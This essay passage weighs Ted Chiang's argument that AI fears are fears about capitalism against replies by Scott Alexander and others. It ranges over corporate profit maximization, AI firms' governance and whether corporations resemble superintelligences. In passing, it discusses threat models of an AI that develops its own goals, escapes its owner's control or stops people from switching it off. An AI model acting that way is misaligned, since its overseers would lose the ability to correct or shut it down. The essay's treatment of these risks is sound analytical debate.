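Some evidence counts against the cynical explanation that AI executives profess fear to advertise their product's power. Solnit (2026), in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private. Some readers suggested that his resignation was itself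 a publicity stunt. Coxon is only one witness, but executives who wanted to advertise this way would sound more afraid in public than in private.

### Scott Alexander's reply

Alexander agrees that companies and the imagined machine are alike. He would have extended the comparison to evolution, which optimizes for reproduction, and politics, which optimizes for getting elected, much as capitalism optimizes for money. Future superintelligences and modern corporations would both be non-human optimizers, so he expects them to share some features, including knowing that human values are complicated and not caring.

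Alexander objects to using the likeness between corporations and paperclip maximizers as a reason not to fear AI. People may call the Pentagon budget a black hole, but nobody has offered the phrase as evidence about whether black holes exist. Chiang's case is worse, Alexander says, because the two things he compares work in the same way. A fusion power plant would work on the same principle as a star, and it would be strange to conclude that nobody will ever build one because stars exist. If anything, stars show that fusion works. By the same logic, a company that pursues money and ignores what its own staff know about human welfare is evidence that an optimizer can behave as Bostrom feared.

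The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2018) made a similar criticism more briefly. He reads Chiang as arguing that capitalism is the only real danger because it exists and superintelligence doesn't, and he calls this a non sequitur.

Alexander thinks Chiang's essay depends on the idea of projection, although Chiang doesn't use the word. Boing Boing did use it in a headline that month. As a psychiatrist, Alexander is reluctant to say that patients are projecting unless he knows them very well. He describes amateur therapists who hear a woman say that her husband hates their children, suggest that she unconsciously hates them herself, and are shocked when the husband turns out to be abusing them.

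Alexander also shows how easy it is to make up such explanations. He jokes that physicists imagined collapsed stars that suck up everything around them because Einstein was a superstar who helped science departments suck up money that should have gone to the arts. He also jokes that nuclear physicists believed in chain reactions because Enrico Fermi's discoveries led to Leo Szilard's letter to President Roosevelt, which led to the atomic bomb and then to two ruined cities. Black holes and chain reactions are both real. If people can explain true beliefs as projection as easily as false ones, such explanations don't help to tell them apart. Chiang's resemblance is closer than Alexander's pun on stars, but so is the one between a chain reaction and the events that led to Hiroshima, and chain reactions are real.

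Finally, Alexander says Chiang has the history wrong. The worry came from Bostrom at Oxford and from Yudkowsky, who Alexander thinks was living in Chicago at the time. The philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the technology billionaires did. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk hostile to the idea, also traces the argument to Bostrom's book and treats Musk and Silicon Valley's investors as people it persuaded. Alexander compares Chiang to someone who dismisses global warming because Hollywood celebrities campaign against it and Hollywood has a problem with sexual harassment.

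Silicon Valley did have some part in this history, since Yudkowsky's institute was taking money from the Silicon Valley investor Peter Thiel by 2006. Still, Chiang's claim that Silicon Valley "unconsciously created" the devil is wrong. But he began by asking why a surprising number of technologists find the scenario convincing, and an idea from Oxford could have caught on in California because it suited the people there.

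### The defence that the essay is about capitalism

Several of Alexander's commenters thought he had missed the point. Komponisto summarized Chiang as saying that capitalism is dangerous for the same kinds of reasons that technology billionaires think AI is dangerous. That argument is compatible with AI being dangerous, and it is stronger if the billionaires are right about what unlimited pursuit of a goal would do, because then they have explained what is wrong with their own companies. Danielsodash suggested worrying about both capitalism and AI. Yodelyak argued that companies that pursue almost nothing but money are the most likely to build a dangerous AI, and that making companies less single-minded would therefore also make AI safer.

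This defence works for the better half of the essay. Chiang's criticism of Uber's car loans doesn't depend on any view about superintelligence, and Alexander goes too far when he says Chiang thinks the analogy "proves" the fears absurd. But Chiang also wrote about AI. He called the warnings fearmongering, said recent advances didn't make him worry about a superintelligence, and told readers they didn't need to worry about DeepMind, Google's AI research division. Critics who complain that he changes the subject have these sentences in mind, and komponisto's summary omits them.

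Other commenters criticized Alexander for giving no reason to think that AI is dangerous. He replied that he would answer an argument about AI itself if Chiang ever made one, and he linked to his own introduction to the subject, the *Superintelligence FAQ*. The reply is fair, since Alexander had set out to refute Chiang's argument, but refuting it doesn't show that its conclusion is false.

### When the origin of a belief counts against it

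The genetic fallacy is rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dozing by the fire and dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. Dreaming is a poor way to find out about molecules, but chemists accept the ring because of later experiments, so the idea's origin is no reason to reject it.

The origin of a belief does count against it when you have only the believer's word for it and whatever produced the belief would have produced it whether or not it was true. If a man says a bridge is unsafe and you learn that he owns the ferry, you have reason to trust him less, because he might have said so about any bridge. If he also gives you photographs of cracked girders, his owning the ferry matters much less, because an engineer can check the girders.

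Even then, the discovery can only cancel the evidence that the believer's word had seemed to provide. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that AI is a serious danger, and that Musk is 80% likely to raise the alarm if it is and 20% likely if it isn't. Hearing him raise the alarm should move the listener from 50% to 80%. If the listener then learns that Musk's temperament makes him 80% likely to raise the alarm in either case, the alarm is no longer evidence of danger, and the listener should go back to 50% but no lower.

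In the summer of 2017 Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilization. If Chiang is right about Musk's psychology, a governor who had only Musk's word for it had good reason to discount the warning. A reader of Bostrom has no such reason, because Bostrom's premises are in print and anyone can check them for mistakes. Chiang is right that the sincerity of the fears "doesn't mean they reflect a real threat", but he is wrong to go from there to telling people not to worry.

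Suspecting projection can still help us decide where to look for a mistake. People who have never been satisfied with what they have may not notice that they have assumed a machine couldn't be satisfied either. Bostrom at least argues for that assumption. He describes a machine that has to make only a fixed number of paperclips but keeps checking the count.

### From projection to McKinsey

By 2021 Chiang was making the kind of argument that Alexander had asked for. Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* describes an essay by Chiang on the "intelligence explosion", the idea that programs will endlessly design better versions of themselves. Chiang found the idea less plausible the more closely he looked at its assumptions. This argument is about machines, so whether it is correct doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

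In his interview that year with the journalist Ezra Klein, Chiang also made what is now his most quoted remark. *Imagining an Alternative to AI-Supercharged Capitalism*, a post on the blog kottke.org, gives it as "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism". The remark resembles his 2017 essay but covers people's fears in general, whereas in the essay Chiang argued that Musk and Gates were seeing themselves in the AI they feared. The remark is convincing for a translator who is afraid of losing her job to software, because she fears what her employer will do with it and isn't projecting anything. It doesn't fit someone who fears that a machine will escape its owner's control, because that could happen just as well in a government laboratory.

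Chiang returned to the subject in the *New Yorker* with *Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?* (2023). The essay begins with common metaphors for AI, such as the genie who grants wishes too literally, and proposes a management consultancy instead. McKinsey works with 90% of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American companies. It helped the drug maker Purdue Pharma to "turbocharge" sales of the painkiller OxyContin during the opioid epidemic, and Chiang says that firms like it made mass layoffs normal. Managers can also avoid blame by claiming to follow the consultants' independent expert advice. Chiang thinks companies already use "the algorithm" in the same way, even though they commissioned it.

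*Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (Schneier, 2023) quotes a passage in which Chiang asks the reader to imagine an AI that is entirely obedient and repeatedly checks that it has understood its instructions. Such an AI would avoid the mistakes of a literal-minded genie, he argues, but it could still do as much harm as McKinsey. Building an AI that offers only socially beneficial solutions wouldn't help either, because most companies would prefer a rival product that did more for shareholder value.

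Chiang grants that the machine obeys, so he avoids the trouble he had with insight in 2017 and no longer has to say what a superintelligence would want or what billionaires unconsciously feel. His argument shows that obedience isn't enough to make AI safe for the public, but it doesn't show that AI will obey. On that point he says only that he isn't very convinced by claims that AI might develop its own goals and stop people from turning it off. Yet he is definite that the doomsday to expect is AI-supercharged corporations wrecking the environment and the working class, not a machine turning the planet into paperclips.

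In the interview *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem* (Crockett, 2025), Chiang says he dislikes the phrase "alignment problem", which refers to the problem of getting AI to pursue what people want. He thinks the phrase suggests that a better algorithm could solve what he regards as the old problem of how to be a good person and build a good society. Large corporations behave much worse than most of the people who work for them, he says, and mathematics won't fix that. He asks whether anyone would want the oil company ExxonMobil to have an AI that did exactly what it was told. But if the AI ignored its instructions and did what was best for the world, he says, ExxonMobil would never buy it.

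The dilemma leaves out the products in between. Language Log's *Annals of Anthropomorphism* (2026) quotes the "constitution" for Anthropic's model Claude. This document describes the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and the company uses it in training. Companies buy Claude even though it refuses some requests. Claude is far from a model that does what is best for the world, but its sales show that buyers will accept some limits on what software does for them.

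In another interview, *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention* (Erickson, 2025), Chiang said that the need for profit shapes AI products. He thinks machine learning could be a tool for scientists like the electron microscope, letting them see patterns they would otherwise miss. But nobody makes billions from electron microscopes, so companies that have spent billions on AI need something to sell to everyone, and he thinks an easy way to avoid effort sells very well.

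Chiang's June 2026 essay in *The Atlantic* is about consciousness. According to *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word* (Toohey, 2026), Chiang calls the constitution a character sheet for a role-playing game and says a chatbot is as fictional as a Julius Caesar would be if the same program wrote his lines. Even if he is right, this has little bearing on the danger, since he doesn't think Facebook is conscious either.

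That October, in *A.I. Stories in the Age of AI Hype*, a conversation with the novelist Charlie Jane Anders (2026), Chiang said it is very easy to see how AI helps capital against labour and very hard to see how it helps labour against capital. He also complained that AI's promoters call it a mere tool, like a hammer, while insisting it will transform the world in a way that hammers don't.

### Claims that events have overtaken

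In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero became the world's best Go player within days by playing against itself. Soon afterward, Chiang reassured his readers that the techniques behind it weren't useful for tasks in the physical world. Those techniques belong to reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and learns from what succeeds. Two years later OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube, and developers now use it to train language models to reason and operate computers.

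Chiang added that we were still a long way from a robot that could walk into your kitchen and cook scrambled eggs. That is a harder test, but it is a poor measure of danger, because a system that can write software and send emails can affect the physical world through the people and machines already in it.

Chiang's contrast between DeepMind, which he thought harmless, and Google's hold over online business is also out of date. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, and the combined division makes the models that Google builds into its search engine and office software. Concerns about Google's market power therefore now extend to its AI research.

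Some of Chiang's later claims have held up less well. He told Crockett in January 2025 that language models no more reason than a telephone switchboard does, and that adding data and computing power was bringing diminishing returns. Models have since proved theorems that no mathematician had managed to prove, so they can't simply be rephrasing what they found on the internet. This weakens Chiang's reassurances about superintelligence but supports his argument about ExxonMobil, which assumes an AI that is better than people at getting things done.

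## Whether a company maximizes profit

To be a maximizer in Bostrom's sense, a company would need a single measure of profit that stayed the same over time, and its managers would always have to choose whatever raised that measure most. A company can want profit without maximizing it, just as most people want money but few would do whatever it took to get a little more.

### The textbook firm and the satisficing firm

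Economics textbooks do describe companies as maximizers. In the simplest model, a firm chooses how much to produce, q, so that its profit, which is revenue minus cost, is as large as possible:

π(q) = R(q) − C(q)

The firm expands as long as one more unit adds more to revenue than to cost. Suppose a workshop can sell q lamps a week if it charges 100 − q dollars for each, and every lamp costs $20 to make. Its weekly profit is q(100 − q) − 20q, or 80q − q². Profit peaks at $1,600, when the workshop sells 40 lamps at $60 each. A forty-first lamp would reduce it to $1,599, so even an ideal profit maximizer stops at 40 lamps a week. The model also doesn't specify what happens to the $1,600, which the owner could spend on holidays.

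Herbert Simon, an economist who also helped to found AI research, thought real managers couldn't do this calculation. The workshop's owner doesn't know exactly how many lamps she would sell at each price, and she has no time to examine every alternative. In papers from the 1950s, Simon argued that people in her position satisfice, as O'Reilly would like companies to do. They search until they find an option that meets their target, and then stop. If the owner is content with $1,200 a week, any output between 20 and 60 lamps meets her target, and she will keep the first one she finds.

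The two models give more similar results if the target rises. Simon thought people raise their targets when they meet them easily. An owner who reaches $1,200, then aims for $1,300 and later for $1,400, will end up near 40 lamps without calculating anything. Defenders of the textbook model point out that searching takes time and money, so stopping early may be the most profitable choice. This may well be true, but it makes the model very hard to refute, because they can explain any missed profit as not worth the search.

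Managers also don't always agree on what to measure. In 2005 John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal published a survey of about 400 financial executives. More than three-quarters said they would give up some of their company's economic value to report smoother earnings, whereas a paperclip maximizer wouldn't give up paperclips to make its output look steadier.

### What the law requires

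Shareholder primacy is the doctrine that managers should run a company for the financial benefit of its shareholders. The economist Milton Friedman defended it in a 1970 magazine essay, *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits*. He argued that executives work for the shareholders, and that an executive who spends company money to cut pollution more than the law requires is in effect taxing the shareholders and deciding how to spend the tax, without having been elected.

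People often forget the limits of Friedman's rule. He expected executives to obey the law and "ethical custom", and he thought they should make as much money as possible because owners generally want that. Commenting on the *Hobby Lobby* case, discussed below, the economist Eric Rasmusen writes that shareholder primacy therefore means a company should pursue whatever its shareholders want, which for most companies and most decisions is money. On this view, shareholders can change the goal whenever they like.

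People who argue that the law requires companies to pursue profit usually cite two American judgments. In *Dodge v. Ford* (1919), two brothers who owned a tenth of the Ford Motor Company sued because Henry Ford was holding back dividends. The company had a surplus of about $112 million, and Ford said he wanted to employ more men, cut the price of his cars and spread the benefits of industry as widely as possible. The Michigan Supreme Court said that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders" and ordered a dividend of about $19 million.

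*eBay v. Newmark* (2010) concerned Craigslist, a website that publishes most classified advertisements for free. eBay owned 28% of it. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, who controlled the rest, adopted a plan to keep eBay from ever taking over, because they wanted to preserve the site as a community service. A Delaware judge struck the plan down. He wrote that the directors of a for-profit company can't defend a policy that openly aims not to maximize the company's economic value for its stockholders.

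Both judgments are narrower than they sound. The Michigan court let Ford go ahead with his expansion, because judges "are not business experts", and the Delaware judge did not make Craigslist charge for its advertisements. American courts generally follow the business judgment rule, under which they don't second-guess directors who make an informed decision in good faith and have no personal stake in it. In 1968 an Illinois court applied the rule to Philip Wrigley, who refused to install lights at the Chicago Cubs' ballpark because he thought baseball was a daytime sport and night games would harm the neighbourhood. A shareholder had complained that the team was losing money by not playing at night. The court sided with Wrigley and suggested that a declining neighbourhood might hurt the company in the long run, which is the kind of reason directors can nearly always find.

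The U.S. Supreme Court (2014) went further in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby*. The owners of Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops, objected on religious grounds to paying for certain contraceptives through their employees' health insurance. Some lower-court judges thought that a for-profit company couldn't exercise religion because its only purpose was to make money. The Supreme Court's majority disagreed, and wrote that modern corporate law doesn't require companies to pursue profit "at the expense of everything else". If its owners agree, a company may spend more on pollution control than the law requires, or treat its workers abroad better than local law demands. According to *Corporate Law After Hobby Lobby*, the Court had never addressed what a corporation is for, and the company's claim would have failed without this view of corporate purpose.

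The Court also rejected the premise behind "slow AI". It called a corporation a form of organization that people use to achieve their ends, and said that a corporation can't do anything apart from those people. Kuipers could accept the second point, since a brain can't do anything apart from its neurons either. But Hobby Lobby was a poor example of a company with a will of its own, because a single family controlled it and agreed about what it should do. The condition "if its owners agree" is much harder to meet in a company with a million shareholders.

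Lynn Stout, a law professor at Cornell, argued in *The Shareholder Value Myth* (2012) that companies have no legal duty to maximize profit. She regarded the famous sentence in *Dodge v. Ford* as an aside in a dispute between a controlling shareholder and a minority. She also denied that shareholders share a single interest that a company could maximize. Some plan to sell next week, while others are saving for a retirement thirty years away. A shareholder who holds the whole market through a fund loses money when one of her companies damages another.

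Leo Strine, then chief justice of Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, answered this argument in 2015. He maintained that directors there must make stockholders' welfare their only goal, and may help others only when doing so serves that goal. He added that only stockholders can elect directors or sue them, so their interests will usually win whatever the theory. Stout is right about what courts enforce, but directors probably do listen mainly to stockholders, as Strine says.

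Directors have the least freedom when someone offers to buy the company for cash, because Delaware courts then expect them to get the best price they can. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than Twitter's advisers thought the company was worth that the directors would have breached their duty by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police public debate.

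### Money that companies leave unclaimed

One can also look for profits that a company could have made and didn't. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues did this in *Does Management Matter?* (2013), an experiment on textile firms near Mumbai. The firms averaged about 270 employees and $7.5 million in annual sales, but dirt and disorder caused so many stains and broken threads that 19% of the workers spent their time checking and mending cloth.

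J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* describes an experiment in which researchers randomly divided 17 firms, with 28 plants among them, into two groups. Consultants spent about a month diagnosing problems at plants in both groups, then four more months helping the 11 treatment firms adopt 38 standard practices, such as keeping the floor tidy, recording defects daily and paying bonuses for good work.

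Quality defects fell by about half, and productivity rose by 17% in the first year. From the changes in quality, output and inventory, the researchers estimated that profit rose by about $325,000 per plant per year. The estimate is indirect and the sample of 17 firms is small, but the firms that received advice also opened more new plants over the next three years, which suggests that the gains were real.

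The owners had missed this money mainly through ignorance. They had never heard of some of the practices, such as daily factory meetings. They had heard of others, such as measuring defects, but apparently didn't believe they would be profitable. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) found that nine years after the experiment, the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, though a large gap remained between them and the control plants. People most often said they had dropped a practice because a manager had left or the directors had no time.

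Large American companies also seem to miss profits, despite having experts and plenty of data. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2019), in *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains*, found that most food, drugstore and general-merchandise chains charge almost the same prices in all their shops, although customers' incomes and the local competition vary widely. A profit maximizer would charge more in shops whose customers are less likely to go elsewhere. By their estimate, the median chain gives up $16 million a year in profit. An earlier draft put the loss at 7 to 9% of profits, according to NBER's *The Effects of Uniform Pricing by US Retail Chains* (2018). DellaVigna and Gentzkow suggest that managers are slow to change, or worry about the chain's image if customers notice different prices.

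The chains may be responding sensibly to poor information when they charge one price everywhere. *Prices and Promotions in U.S. Retail Markets* (Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Lin, 2019) estimated demand for 2,000 brands and found that shops in the same chain face quite similar demand, and that a chain can't easily tell from its own data which shops could charge more. Avner Strulov-Shlain (2023) avoids part of this difficulty by looking at prices that end in 99 cents. Shoppers treat the step from $4.99 to $5.00 as if it were more than 20 cents, but retailers set prices as if the effect were much smaller. He estimates that this mistake costs retailers 1 to 4% of gross profit.

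These studies count against the idea that companies consistently choose whatever raises profit most, but they provide little evidence about companies' goals. The Mumbai owners missed out on $325,000 a year because they didn't know how to get it, not because they put their workers or the river ahead of profit. Craigslist is better evidence of a different goal, since the men who ran it knew they could charge for more advertisements and chose not to.

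### Selection among companies

Economists have long answered such evidence by arguing, as Stross does, that because of competition, the companies that survive may look like maximizers even if none of them ever tried to maximize. Armen Alchian gave the classic version in a 1950 paper, *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*. He imagines thousands of travellers who set out from Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. A later observer would find travellers still moving only on that road, and might credit them with foresight when they had just been lucky.

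But Alchian also saw that a company can survive without making the largest profit possible. It only has to make a profit and keep up with its rivals, so if all the companies in a profitable business are badly run, badly run companies will survive.

Selection seems to have been weak among the Mumbai firms, because successful firms couldn't easily take business from unsuccessful ones. Bloom and colleagues say that competition had not forced the badly managed firms to close because the well-managed ones couldn't easily grow. Bloom (2011), an earlier policy brief also called *Does Management Matter?*, explains why. India charged 50% tariffs on Chinese imports and restricted foreign ownership. Its courts were so overloaded that owners could hardly prosecute a manager for fraud, so they were reluctant to trust anyone outside the family. A firm could therefore grow only as far as the family could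 supervise it.

*The Mortality of Companies* (Daepp et al., 2015) covers more than 25,000 companies that were publicly traded in North America between 1950 and 2009. About half of any group disappeared within roughly a decade, whatever business they were in. At that rate, about 31 of 1,000 companies would remain after fifty years.

This turnover is weaker support for Alchian than it first appears, because a company's chance of disappearing in a given year hardly depended on whether it was five or fifty years old. If markets steadily weeded out badly run companies, the older ones should be better run and disappear less often. Perhaps markets change so fast that being well adapted to the 1970s doesn't help in the 1990s. Or most of the weeding may happen before companies sell shares to the public, since studies that include small businesses generally find that young ones fail more often. The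 data also count a company as dead when another buys it, and mergers and acquisitions, which healthy companies go through too, ended far more of these companies than bankruptcy did.

Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson (2008) tested selection more directly by following American factories that made nearly identical goods, such as bread, ice and ready-mixed concrete. Factories were more likely to close if they were less productive, but weak demand for their goods mattered even more. So markets do eliminate unprofitable businesses, but partly for reasons that have little to do with how well they are run. A company with a good location or loyal customers can afford to give up some profit for a long time.

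### Capital as the maximizer

Marxists have a version of the comparison that doesn't require any company to be a maximizer. In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx contrasts two ways of using money. In the first, a weaver sells linen for £2 and spends it on a Bible. Marx writes this as C–M–C, for commodity, money, commodity. The weaver wanted the Bible, so he can stop once he has it.

A merchant who buys cotton for £100 to sell it for £110 follows the sequence M–C–M′, where M′ is the original sum plus a gain. He has no use for the cotton. Once he has £110, he again holds money that he could use to make more, so there is no natural point at which to stop. At 10% a round, £100 grows to more than £1,000 in 25 rounds. Marx calls money used in this way capital and says that its movement has no limits.

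Marx also explains why owners keep reinvesting their profits. The owner of the lamp workshop could spend her $1,600 on holidays, but a rival who spends his on better machines may soon make lamps for less than $20 and undersell her. She has to buy machines too, which takes most of her profit. Competition therefore forces each owner to keep enlarging his capital just to preserve it. Marx calls the capitalist "capital personified". One can accept this account of reinvestment and still reject his theory that the gain comes from workers' unpaid labour.

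Capital fits the paperclip story better than the company does because its growth has no natural end. Large companies pay out enormous sums in dividends and share buybacks, which a company bent on growth wouldn't do. Reinvestment can still continue because many shareholders put the money into other companies. An ageing tobacco firm can shrink while the money it earned goes into data centres. Money that shareholders spend on yachts stops being capital, but in Marx's account, competition limits how much they can spend this way.

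Capital is a poor fit in one respect, because Bostrom's machine plans ahead and nobody is in charge of capital. In Marx's theory, each owner who buys machines to get ahead of his rivals helps lower the rate of profit for all of them, and recurring crises destroy capital on a large scale. A competent maximizer would avoid both outcomes. Marx describes a process that grows because of how its parts affect one another, like an epidemic. It can do a great deal of damage without any strategy, although people who own a lot of capital do make plans to protect it.

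### Changing the goal by charter

O'Reilly thinks people can give companies a better goal, but if the pressure to make money comes from competition, rewording a charter will make little difference. AI developers are now the largest test of this. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, notes that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all say they work for the benefit of humanity. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary company, while OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations.

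In an ordinary company, directors who want to spend money on the public have to present it as good for shareholders. The directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company materially affects and the public benefit named in its charter. They decide how to strike that balance, so they may give up profit for the public good. Hardly anyone can force them to, because only shareholders can sue over the balance, not the other people affected. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

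OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns, with the earliest investors limited to 100 times their money. In October 2025 it turned this arm into a public benefit corporation and removed the caps. Investors influenced this change, and SoftBank had reserved the right to reduce a promised investment if it didn't happen by the end of the year. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the California attorney general said his office had won concessions to protect the charity's assets and put safety first.

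The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company. The Foundation owns about 26% of the company, and a special share would let it control the board even if it sold that stake (Bracy, 2026, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*). Its control is a strong safeguard on paper because it has a charitable purpose, but the two boards have almost the same members. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a site run by critics of the arrangement, reports that only two of the Foundation's 11 directors are not on the company's board. One of the two is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026 and whose appointment met a condition of the agreement with California. By June 2026 OpenAI had also filed confidentially to sell shares to the public (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*),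 so the Foundation may soon have to deal with many more shareholders.

On 20 November 2026, Anthropic completed the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $94 billion worth. Its main safeguard against pressure to maximize profit is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which describes the company to prospective investors, says that the trust holds a special class of shares with no claim on profits but with the right to elect a majority of the board. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) set out the original plan, under which the trust would elect more directors over time. The trust now elects four of the seven directors.

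Shareholders elect the other three directors in a general vote, but public investors can't decide that vote either. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), a single share held by the seven founders carries 50.1% of the vote, and ordinary shares carry the other 49.9%. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock, but in a class with no general vote. Investors who think Anthropic spends too much on safety can sell their shares but can't vote the directors out.

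This protects the company from its investors more than from its founders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He also thinks the trust looks like a general good-governance body, with no particular focus on AI safety. The trustees choose their own successors, so their independence will depend a good deal on whom they pick.

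Benefit to humanity is also much harder to measure than profit. Everyone can see when a company misses its profit target, but an outsider can't easily check directors' claim that releasing a powerful model quickly is best for humanity, especially if the quick release is also the profitable one. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly. Listed public benefit corporations such as the glasses maker Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade offer few lessons, because they are far smaller.

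On Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic says that it will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over the work of building better AI, and that it won't slow down on its own because a slowdown is useful only if the whole industry takes part. That puts it in the same position as Alchian's travellers and Marx's factory owners, even though its directors, unlike most, have a legal right to accept less profit.

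## How intelligent and how fast a company is

The damage an optimizer can do depends on its abilities as well as its goal. Bostrom's machine can turn the Earth into paperclips because nobody can outwit it or react in time. A company that pursued only profit would be much less dangerous if it were no smarter or faster than its own staff.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group or system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

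AISafety.info, a website that answers common questions about AI risk, says companies are closest to collective superintelligence. A company can design every part of a smartphone, or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. But no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity. Companies also fall short of Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence, which requires a system much more powerful than any present human group. One commenter on the article thinks better organization might still help a great deal, because minds working side by side differ only by luck, but a clever enough division of labour might make ordinary minds work as parts of a greater one.

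### Airliners and chess

Yudkowsky compares companies with superintelligences property by property in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia he helped to found. He thinks companies are strongly superhuman at tasks that many people can work on in parallel. For example, Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could alone.

On tasks that people can't divide, Yudkowsky puts companies at or below the level of a very good human. If a company the size of Microsoft had played Go against the world champion in 2010, it could have used the strongest player on its staff, but the other employees would have added little and the champion would still have won. Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than like airliner design, and that companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee and often worse than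 their chief executive.

His other example is a chess game that Kasparov played over the internet in 1999, two years after he lost to Deep Blue. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries played against him, choosing their moves by vote at a pace of one a day. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves.

The game is better evidence that organization helps a crowd play well than Yudkowsky allows. Three years earlier, another champion, Anatoly Karpov, had easily beaten an online crowd, so the organizers gave Kasparov's opponents four young expert advisers and a discussion forum. One of the advisers, 15-year-old Irina Krush, recorded everyone's suggestions and their refutations, and players much stronger than her began to send her their ideas. The voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. Many commentators thought the crowd was at least level with Kasparov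 for part of the game, and he said he had never put so much effort into any other game. Still, the crowd lost, and it needed a day for each move and some help from chess computers.

Because companies consist of people, they have many of the abilities that make a superintelligence dangerous. They can plan across fields, understand their place in the world, and deceive people. But for the same reason, outsiders can usually understand what a company is doing. Unless its researchers have discovered something secret, other people could have thought of its strategies. A superintelligence might use tactics that no human has imagined.

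### Strategies that outsiders can improve on

Yudkowsky denies that companies are superintelligent mainly because they aren't "efficient", a term he defines in Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you if you can't predict which way its estimates will be wrong. Prices of heavily traded shares come close to this over short periods, since hardly anybody can reliably predict which will be 10% higher next month. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if you can never think of a strategy that would serve its goals better than the one it chooses. A strong chess program is instrumentally efficient relative to an amateur, so if its move looks like a blunder, the amateur should conclude that he has missed something.

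Nobody thinks companies are instrumentally efficient, which would mean that people couldn't find better ways for them to reach their goals. A company's share price often jumps when it fires a chief executive whom investors had long considered a mistake. The mistake lasted for years because investors had no way to profit from correcting it. The Mumbai textile firms weren't efficient either, since consultants found better ways to run them after a month. Yudkowsky adds that if companies were instrumentally efficient, anyone could get the best nuclear power plant humans can imagine just by writing the right contract.

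One commenter on the page objects that a system can be dangerous without being better than people at everything. Most arguments about AI risk assume only a system that is smarter than people in some ways, so the commenter thinks Yudkowsky's definition matters little to how people use the comparison. The commenter is right about harm, since a tobacco company can make mistakes for years and still kill a great many customers. But efficiency matters to anyone who has to oppose the system. If outsiders can think of better strategies than a company can, they have a fair chance of anticipating what it will do.

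### The best of a thousand ideas

People can't easily divide the work of having a good idea, but a company can ask everyone for one and keep the best. Robert Miles built a simple model to find out how much this helps. He treats the quality of one person's idea as a random draw from a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 100 and a spread (standard deviation) of 20. About two-thirds of ideas then score between 80 and 120. If n people have ideas independently, the expected quality of the best one is

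E(n) = 100 + 20 × a(n)

Here a(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. It is about 1.54 for 10 people, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000, so the best idea scores about 131, 150 and 165. For large n, a(n) grows very slowly, roughly as √(2 ln n). Ten people raise the score by 31 points, but it takes nearly 600 to double that gain. All eight billion people on Earth would reach only about 228.

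In his video, Miles gives lower figures of 107 for two people, about 125 for a hundred and about 135 for a thousand. These fit a spread of 10 to 12 rather than the 20 he mentions, but the curve flattens in the same way.

Miles grants that a team of a thousand is superintelligent in a sense. With a spread of 20, one person would match its expected best idea only about once in 1,700 tries. But he thinks real companies do worse than the model, because people who work on the same problem tend to have similar ideas rather than independent ones, and because somebody has to recognize the best idea.

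A small extension of the model shows roughly how much this matters. Suppose the ideas have a correlation of 0.5 with one another and the manager misjudges each one by a random error with a spread of 20.

| People | Independent ideas, perfect manager | Correlated ideas, perfect manager | Correlated ideas, fallible manager |
|---|---|---|---|
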